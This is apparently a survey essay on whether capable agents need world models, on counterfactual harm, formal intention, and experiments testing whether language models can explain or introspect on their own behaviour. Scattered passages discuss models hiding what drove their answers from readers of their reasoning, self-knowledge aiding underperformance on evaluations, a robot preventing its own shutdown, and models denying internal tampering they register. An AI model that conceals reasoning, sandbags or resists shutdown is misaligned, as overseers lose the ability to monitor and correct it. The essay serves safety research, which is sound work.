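The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of its environment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and no agent in the real world sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, although its choices give a less accurate estimate of what it has learned. The proof for such agents requires a failure rate below one half.

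Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops another requirement, so that agents need to do well only on average. His proofs turn predictions into bets. Suppose an agent bets on whether various events will happen, each of which has either an 80% or a 20% chance. Always betting on the likelier outcome wins 80% of the bets, and always betting against it wins 20%. If the agent's winnings are 5% below the best possible, it is betting against the likelier outcome less than 7% of the time, so it must be able to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

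Bets like these show only whether the agent puts an event's probability above or below 50%. An agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%, so it can bet perfectly without telling the two apart. Nayebi recovers the actual probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying those odds. An agent that chooses well across the whole range must have fairly accurate probabilities.

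Deciding whether to attempt a plan is a similar choice, since the plan is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above a threshold set by the stakes. An agent that faced many plans with different stakes would need accurate probabilities to choose well among them. If it faced just one plan, it would only need to know whether the chance of success was above the threshold.

Nayebi also proves that a competent agent needs memory. Suppose a locksmith comes to two identical doors and has seen a guard go through one of them. If she didn't remember which one, she would have to make the same bet about what is behind each door, and would lose at least one of the bets more often than necessary. But the result applies only to distinctions that matter for the agent's tasks, so if no task depends on whether there is a guard, the agent can be competent without remembering him.

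### Why knowing the effects of actions does not settle counterfactuals

These theorems show that an agent needs a model of interventions, which it can use to predict the effects of its actions. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect model of this kind doesn't generally determine what would have happened in a particular past case if the agent had acted differently.

Suppose a lockmaker tosses a fair coin, U, to decide how to build each lock. A locksmith can use either a thick pick (X = 0) or a thin one (X = 1). Y is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. Any attempt ruins the lock, so nobody can try both picks on the same lock.

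In Model A, Y = X XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so each lock opens with one pick but not the other. In Model B, Y = U, so half the locks open with either pick and the other half open with neither.

| Coin | Model A, thick pick | Model A, thin pick | Model B, thick pick | Model B, thin pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Stays shut | Opens | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| U = 1 | Opens | Stays shut | Opens | Opens |

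In both models, each pick opens half the locks. The locksmith could ruin a thousand locks without finding out which model is right.

Now she tries the thick pick on a lock and it opens, so X = 0 and Y = 1. Would the thin pick have opened it too? The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind these results, answers such questions in three steps:

1. **Abduction** uses what happened to infer the hidden facts. In both models, the thick pick works only if U = 1, so the coin must have come up 1.
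2. **Action** changes the one thing in question. X becomes 1, and U stays at 1 because this is still the same lock.
3. **Prediction** works out the result. In Model A, Y = 1 XOR 1 = 0, so the thin pick would have failed. In Model B, Y = U = 1, so it would have worked.

The models predict the same results for every possible experiment but imply opposite answers about this lock. To choose between them, the locksmith would need to know how the hidden fact and her choice combine to produce the result. Researchers call a model that includes this information a structural causal model.

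A planner can often manage without counterfactual knowledge. On a new lock, the locksmith has an even chance with either pick under both models. If attempts didn't ruin the locks, the difference between the models would matter a great deal, because after the thick pick failed, the thin one would be certain to work under Model A and certain to fail under Model B. But whether the thin pick will work now is a question about the future, which she could answer by trying it.

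Reasoning about how a belief could be wrong is usually about the present or future too. For example, an agent that knows how decoys behave can check for one without working out how a past attack would have gone.

The gap between interventions and counterfactuals also disappears when each action in a given state has only one possible result. Nayebi notes that knowing the effects of interventions is then the same as knowing the rule that produces them. A computer program that uses no randomness does the same thing whenever it starts from the same state with the same input, so an agent with a copy of the program can find out what would have happened by running it again with one thing changed.

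### Counterfactuals and the avoidance of harm

Counterfactuals matter more for judging whether an action did harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, compared with 50% without treatment.

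| Per 100 patients | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Second treatment | 40 | 10 | 80 |

Doctors prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. But survival figures alone can't show the difference, since no patient can be both treated and untreated. The paper defines the harm an action does as how much better off the person would have been under a default action, here no treatment. It counts only cases where they would have been better off, and averages over what might have happened. By this measure the second treatment does harm and the first does none.

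Most machine learning systems learn by maximising a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. The paper proves that, for almost any such score, there is some change in the environment after which a system that maximises it may choose a needlessly harmful action, one that does more harm than an available alternative without giving the person a better result on average. Retraining the system on the same score in the new environment doesn't help.

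Swapping the treatments' effects shows why. Suppose the designers penalise deaths under the second treatment more heavily, so the system learns to choose the first. Then the effects are swapped, so that the first treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, while the second cures 60% and does nothing to the rest. The survival rates stay the same, so the system keeps choosing the first treatment, which now kills people. If the designers had penalised the first treatment instead, the system would have chosen the harmful treatment before the swap. They could revise the penalty after the swap, but then they would be doing the counterfactual reasoning themselves.

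The harm can be large compared with what the system gains. The paper applies its definition to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one provides 2% less benefit but reduces expected harm by 90%.

The theorem proves that such changes exist, not that they are common. It also depends on the choice of a default action and on a definition of harm that some researchers dispute. *Counterfactual harm* argues that one rival causal definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful. Still, the result complicates any attempt to make AI safer by keeping it from reasoning about counterfactuals, because a system without this ability might be worse at planning harm but would also be worse at avoiding accidental harm.

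### A formal account of intention

A precise test of which outcomes a system is acting for helps to tell whether it is carrying out a plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention relative to an agent's beliefs, represented as probabilities over causal models, and its wants, represented as a utility for each outcome.

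Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on that definition. In their simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

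The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. If a robot stops people from switching it off so that it can finish fetching coffee, it intends to stay on. If nobody were going to switch it off, it could fetch the coffee without stopping anyone.

Ward and colleagues argue that their definition of intention fixes a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos to keep a user watching, and its best possible result is for the user to fall asleep with the app running. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends this, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its decision can affect.

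Bob doesn't intend to harm Alice, either by Ward and colleagues' definition or by common sense. Yet his plan would clearly have been harmful if people had been asleep in the car. An AI system could likewise carry out a harmful plan without intending the harm, and a search for malicious intentions could miss it. Lawyers call this category oblique intent, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to include side effects that the agent foresaw.

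Under this definition, an agent needs beliefs about what its actions cause to act on purpose, but those beliefs can be false. It doesn't have to ask itself whether it would still act if the outcome were guaranteed, because an observer can ask that instead. Acting on purpose therefore requires only simple, forward-looking what-if reasoning.

Ward and colleagues also offer a version that observers can use without knowing what an agent believes. The observers fix an outcome and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it. So getting the coin was not, on its own, the reason for its behaviour.

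When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked the language model GPT-4 about taking aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance.

The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more suspicious. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree when an agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only for a definite gain, but real models may not meet those conditions.

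### Knowledge of the environment and knowledge of oneself

The world-model theorems are about an agent's environment, but the boundary between the two depends on what counts as an action. If "pick the lock" is a single action, a locksmith's clumsy hands are part of the environment and make the action less likely to work. An agent that reaches distant goals would then need a fairly accurate estimate of its own success rate at picking locks, which is a kind of self-knowledge.

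A language model's basic actions are much smaller, such as choosing the next word or running a command. A model might know exactly what a command will do without knowing whether it will think of the right command when it needs to. The theorems don't require it to know this, or to know which facts it has learned or why it made a choice. Nayebi's argument implies that an agent needs such knowledge to be competent only if its tasks depend on it.

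The theorems don't show that a competent agent can explain what it knows. When Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", they mean only that the agent has learned a causal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues write that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An outsider can extract the model by giving the agent many goals and recording its choices, even if the agent can't describe any of it.

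The theorems give a developer only limited support for an inability argument. They imply that a system without an accurate causal model of computer networks can't perform well across all the goals and changes they consider. But a harmful plan has to succeed only once, against one network, and a system with a poor model might get lucky or might have practised on a similar network. The theorems also don't show which real systems have a good model.

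## Experiments that ask models to explain their own answers

Language models can explain how locks work, but explaining their own answers is a harder test of that ability. Researchers usually ask a model what its answer depended on, or what it would answer if the question were different. They then ask it the changed question and compare its new answer with its explanation or prediction.

A model's account of its own answer is accurate if it matches the model's behaviour, but an accurate account isn't necessarily based on self-knowledge. The model may have drawn on its own internal states, or it may have guessed from common sense about the question or from what it learned in training about AI models. Many of the experiments therefore also ask a second model about the first, to see whether the second model's answers are equally accurate.

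### Editing a question to change the answer

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three simple prediction tasks. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (from age and education), whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (from floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), and whether a patient has heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

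The researchers tested each model on every possible combination of these facts, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases per task, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to edit each case so that its own answer would flip. One version of the request allowed any edit, and the other asked for the smallest edit that would work.

Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with a 65-year-old who has a sixth-grade education and whom the model places below $50,000. When free to make any edit, the model changes the person to a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The researchers measure the size of an edit by dividing the change in each fact by its full range and averaging the results. Here, age changes by 30 years out of a possible 79 (0.38) and education by 12 steps out of 23 (0.52), so the size is 0.45. Suppose the nearest case that the model would place above $50,000 is a 65-year-old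 with a bachelor's degree, at a distance of 0.26. The edit then works but overshoots by 0.19. When asked for the smallest edit, the model only lowers the age to 55, which is an edit of size 0.06 and doesn't change the answer.

The results, averaged over the seven models, follow the same pattern:

| Task | Any edit: answer flipped | Any edit: average overshoot | Smallest edit: answer flipped | Smallest edit: average overshoot when it flipped |
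|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

The large edits reveal very little about self-knowledge, though they aren't really mistakes, since nobody had asked for small ones. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the biggest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone could have guessed that this would work. Asking for the smallest edit does test self-knowledge, and most of those edits failed. The highest success rate was 67%, by Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income task, and no model found the exact smallest edit more than 32% of the time.

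Two simpler explanations don't fit the results well: that the models' answers were too erratic to predict, and that the models were bad at calculating the size of an edit. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Trouble with calculation could have hurt the weaker models, but in a separate test o3 always picked the nearest of four cases, and the DeepSeek models almost always did.

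In the 30 examples that the researchers read, the reasoning that one DeepSeek model wrote before answering covered what makes houses expensive, but never how the model itself would judge the edited house. Telling it to predict its own answer for at least five possible edits raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The model seems to have had some knowledge of houses but little of its own judgement of them. An agent with this weakness could still plan, but it would struggle with any plan that depended on a decision it had not yet made.

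### Predicting one's own answers

An earlier experiment found more self-knowledge, though only after training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they hadn't given. For example, a model might have to say what the second letter of its answer would be if asked to continue a list of animals. If it would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should expect "a" 70% of the time.

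At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 33% to 49%.

They also trained each model to predict another model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, reached only 31.8% after training on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so the gap remained.

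In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that could already predict its own behaviour and trained it to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it that its behaviour had changed. On questions where its answers changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22%, so it can't have been relying only on memory of its earlier answers.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models work out part of the answer internally and then identify the property they were asked about. This would explain why they couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no special insight into whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

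Later work has narrowed what the experiment can prove. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed special training and that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. Any model predicts a similar model better than a dissimilar one, and each model is most similar to itself. The paper compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences, and found that each model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than the similarity predicted. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that Binder's models had access that outsiders lacked, but argues that a model can simulate its own answer without representing its internal states as states.

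For planning, it matters more whether this ability extends beyond second letters to more consequential behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, discriminating, breaking rules as an agent and dropping a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each of nine models did these things in different situations, then asked the models to predict the rates. The nine included three large, recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

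The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
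| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

Models made better predictions when they saw the questions, but they had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. Asking a model about "you" mainly made its predictions more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates for themselves that were, on average, 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never drop a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but in some subjects it often did.

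The experiment did not find that larger models were better at this, though it could have missed a small improvement. Its results for agents are also less conclusive than those for single answers, because the models were given only the starting situation and had to predict a long interaction.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on four models. The models learned to predict the behaviours they had trained on, but the training also changed those behaviours, so the predictions partly described how the models used to act. The skill didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar think the two experiments require different abilities. The second letter of an answer already exists somewhere in the computation that produces the answer, so training can teach a model to report it, but no single computation contains how often a model lies across a hundred situations.

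### Habits that nobody described

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models can sometimes describe a habit without being trained to describe themselves. They trained models on examples of a behaviour without stating what the examples had in common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on examples of insecure code can state "The code I write is insecure".

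Follow-up work suggests that the effect extends to more worrying traits. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes a study by Vaugrante and colleagues of models that had become broadly misaligned through training. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings shifted again when the researchers trained them back towards good behaviour.

The tasks differ, which may explain why this seems at odds with the poor results in *Strangers to Themselves*. A model that always writes insecure code has one strong habit that sets it apart from most AI models. Blandfort and Pawar's task required knowledge of how a weaker tendency varied between situations.

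It's also unclear how much the model has noticed about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, is enough to produce this kind of self-description. Perhaps the training pushes the model towards insecurity as a theme, which affects both its code and what it says about its code. If so, the description would be true even though the model hadn't observed anything about itself.

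Even so, a developer can't assume that a model's knowledge of itself is limited to what people have told it. Any further self-knowledge could help auditors, who could ask the model about habits they hadn't thought to test for. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* warns that the same knowledge might help a model underperform on evaluations.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

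Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad intentions by reading it. This works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions and found that models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

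An account can leave out a cause and still be informative, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help someone else to predict it. A model first answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two respects. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

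gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.25, or 36%.

All 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, had gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers drew the same conclusion when the predictor read the model's written reasoning instead of its explanation. The gains are averages, and on particular sets of questions some models' explanations didn't improve the predictions or made them worse.

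To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers swapped in explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Part of that difference could arise because a model explaining itself can draw on its own written reasoning, which the other models don't have access to. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out any reasoning beforehand, also had an advantage of about 2 points when explaining their own answers. This is evidence of self-knowledge, though most of the gain came from information that other models could also supply.

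Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when the alternative was to swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve into the men.

These findings are compatible with the failed edits in the 2025 study. An explanation that correctly names age as important helps predict how the model will judge a much older patient, but it doesn't give the exact age at which the answer changes. Neither study gave the models a reason to hide why they answered as they did. A model with a harmful plan would have such a reason, so these results can't establish that reading its reasoning would expose the plan.

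### Training models to explain their own computations

Models may explain themselves badly because developers have rarely rewarded them for doing it well. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to explain itself better. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, choosing the questions so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be.

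Before training, Qwen gave a fully correct reply 9% of the time, mostly because its replies hardly ever acknowledged that the hint had made a difference. After training, it reached 83%. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the same explanations of Qwen, reached 58%. Binder found no such advantage for self-explanation in a similar task. The objection about similarity applies here too, and Li and colleagues found that models were better at explaining other models whose activations resembled their own.

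Training also changes a model's behaviour, so a model that learns to explain its old behaviour may be wrong about its new behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training models on explanations of their earlier answers, with a penalty for letting their ordinary answers drift. The answers still drifted a little, but the models learned to explain their current behaviour from the outdated explanations. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests.

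Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the old behaviour better. This may partly explain why Blandfort and Pawar's trained models described their old behaviour, although those models also had to predict rates, which is harder.

Guo and colleagues also altered the activations of the model that explained itself well. Changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to reuse some of the computation that produces the answer.

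An inability argument that relies on a model's failure to explain itself may not hold for long, because tens of thousands of training examples were enough to give an 8-billion-parameter model a skill it had almost completely lacked. Developers also have good reasons to train the skill, since it would help them understand and debug their models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same training could make a misaligned model better at deception.

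### Rationalisations or reports?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that all of a model's explanations of its own answers are rationalisations, or even imitations of rationalisations. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again to predict more text. In Sarkar's view, this second run has no access to the weights, activations or training data behind the first, so its text can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't solve this, because the explanation is still predicted text. He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe.

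Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. Sarkar wants AI systems to warn users that the systems can't explain their own behaviour. They could still offer arguments for and against an answer, which might help people think critically about it.

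The weak point in his argument is the premise that the second run has no access to the first. Both runs use the same weights, even though the model can't read them as a list of numbers. Given the original question, the second run can repeat much of the computation that produced the answer. Binder's models seem to have done something like this, and the shared activations in *Introspective Coupling* are more direct evidence of it. Also, if an explanation only resembled a justification, it shouldn't help predictors more than an equally plausible one from a different model.

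Sarkar is closer to the truth about models without special training. Qwen's 9% on the hint task, the generic self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves* and GPT-5.2's supposed principle all look like rationalisation. Even the positive results mostly show that a model's account fits its behaviour, which it can do for the wrong reason. In one example from *Can LLMs Introspect?*, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well, so the models' success need not have involved introspection.

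Sarkar wants an explanation to describe the mechanism behind an answer, but a planner only needs to predict its own actions. The models in Binder's experiment could predict a word or two of their own output but not a film review, and most harmful plans would take far more steps than a review. However, the experiment didn't let the models reason in writing before predicting.

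## Experiments that alter a model's internal states

Asking a model more questions rarely shows whether it is introspecting or confabulating. Models learn from many people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so they can write convincing reports of an inner life whether or not those reports match their internal states.

Researchers can change a model's internal state so that they know what a correct report of it would be. They can then check whether the model's report changes when the state does.

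### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used a method called concept injection. He added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed. The main version has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is roughly the pattern for bread.
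2. Multiply this pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations in one of the model's layers, the stages through which it processes text.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. Ask the same question in runs without any injection, and compare the answers.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. If they are (5, 1, 2) for bread and average (3, 1, 4) for other words, the pattern for bread is the difference, (2, 0, −2). Injecting it at strength 2 changes activations of (1, 3, 3) to (5, 3, −1) without changing the text that the model reads.

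To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word for it, and had to name the right concept. In one failed trial, Claude denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and only then reported an injected thought. By then it could have been reacting to its own strange sentence, as any reader might.

The yes-or-no question also matters because, if the researcher only asks what a model is thinking about, the injected pattern may push it to say "bread" without its having recognised anything. To answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", the model has to turn the pattern for bread into a statement about its own internal state.

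### What Claude noticed

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials. This was with the most effective strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so the average over all settings would be lower. None of the Claude models that Anthropic had released to the public reported an injected thought in 100 untouched runs. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.)

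Lindsey tested other explanations for the models' reports of injected thoughts. Injection might make a model say yes to everything, but it didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was normally no. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. When Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns were harder to detect than real concepts, producing reports of an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

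In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections made it incoherent or led it to write about the concept instead of answering the question. Success also depended on warning Claude that someone might inject a thought. When Claude was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested that it had recognised the injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

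### Recalled intentions and deliberate control

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models keep track of what they meant to say. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident.

Claude could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" made no sense. To test this, Lindsey injected the pattern for bread earlier, while Claude was reading the sentence. The conversation looked the same, but Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having chosen it. An unrelated pattern had less effect, and injecting the pattern for bread after the answer didn't work. Claude therefore seems to have consulted its earlier activations, which normally contain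 traces of what it was about to say.

This is the most realistic of the experiments, since users sometimes write part of a model's response themselves to get around its safety training. It also shows introspection and confabulation occurring together. Claude checked a real internal record, but the experimenters had altered it, and Claude made up an explanation to fit it.

In the last experiment, Lindsey tested whether Claude could control its internal states. Claude was told to copy out a sentence while either thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or not thinking about it. The activation pattern for aquariums was stronger when Claude was told to think about them. It was weaker when Claude was told not to, but usually still above its normal level. Promising Claude a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as instructing it to. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded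 by the final layer, so the model could represent the concept internally without it affecting the copied sentence.

All the Claude models could do this to some extent, and the older ones often showed a bigger difference between the two instructions. But Lindsey points out that this control may not require introspection. A model that can bring up a topic on request already has ways of making a concept more active, and these may work even when it is writing about something else.

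### A signal that the model denies

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model answered, so it might have distorted the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection*, which tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed beforehand. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Any trace of the concept had to come from the stored results of the earlier processing, which a language model uses as it continues a text.

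At first, the model appeared not to detect injections, since the probability that it would answer yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt containing an argument that AI introspection is possible, an explanation of how information from earlier processing reaches later processing, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a yes rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

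Results from other prompts don't support the idea that the model needed an accurate explanation of how to introspect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of wording and background text, and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy on injected and untouched runs. The prompt with the document scored (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%. The same document scored 84% when combined with a false claim that researchers had retrained the model towards a concept. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", combined with meaningless filler text, also scored 84%. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

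The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection. If the injected concept is still active, a model can say that something is salient without knowing that anyone interfered with it.

The researchers also asked the Qwen model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. They measured its success in bits, where 0 means its choices reveal nothing about the concept and 3.17 (log₂ 9) means they identify it perfectly. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". These results show that information about the particular concept persisted. Yet with the same prompt, the model could not tell injected runs from untouched ones, so naming a concept may require only that its pattern persists.

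Injection hardly changed responses to unrelated questions with obvious answers. It shifted responses to trickier unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, and with some prompts it shifted these more than responses to the questions about injection. Some of the effect on the questions about injection may therefore come from general uncertainty.

The researchers used the logit lens, which estimates what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, the estimated answer around layer 60 of 64 was almost always yes, but the last few layers suppressed it.

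Training may have taught models to deny noticing changes to their internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe related results from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traced detection in a Gemma model to internal features that switch off a default "no". Removing the patterns involved in refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A model that says it noticed nothing may therefore still contain information about the change, which is a problem for any inability argument based on the model's own answers.

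### Noticing oneself or noticing something odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, challenges this line of research. It sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access: a model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation: the model must form a representation about one of its own states, such as "my normal state has changed", and base its report on that representation.

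Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In the experiment where models predicted labels computed from their own activations, simple classifiers did just as well using only the input text. When Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, still computed from activations but unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

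A second experiment concerned conflicting beliefs. A model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris while its prompt says it is Rome. Researchers measured the strength of each belief in the activations, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the level for its original belief 48% of the time. A classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting text, was right 57% of the time. The model could have based its correct predictions on something simple, such as how well known the places are.

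Concept injection meets the first condition, because the input is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't show that the second is met. An ordinary program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would detect many injections without representing anything about itself.

They also suspected that models were detecting oddness in general. In Lindsey's experiment, only the injected runs were odd, so a model that detected any kind of oddness would have scored just as well. They therefore added runs in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

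Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern on the original task, with a fair number of detections and few false positives. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was unusual. This mistake is understandable, since the prompt had also put a concept into the model's "mind" in an unusual way, and the model had no option to say so. When the next version added that option, Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

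This result seriously weakens the claim that these models detect tampering. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because a system could observe its own state accurately without knowing where that state came from. A person can notice that a song is stuck in her head without knowing whether she heard it or remembered it. Singh and colleagues accept this and conclude only that success on the original task is not enough. They also think developers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

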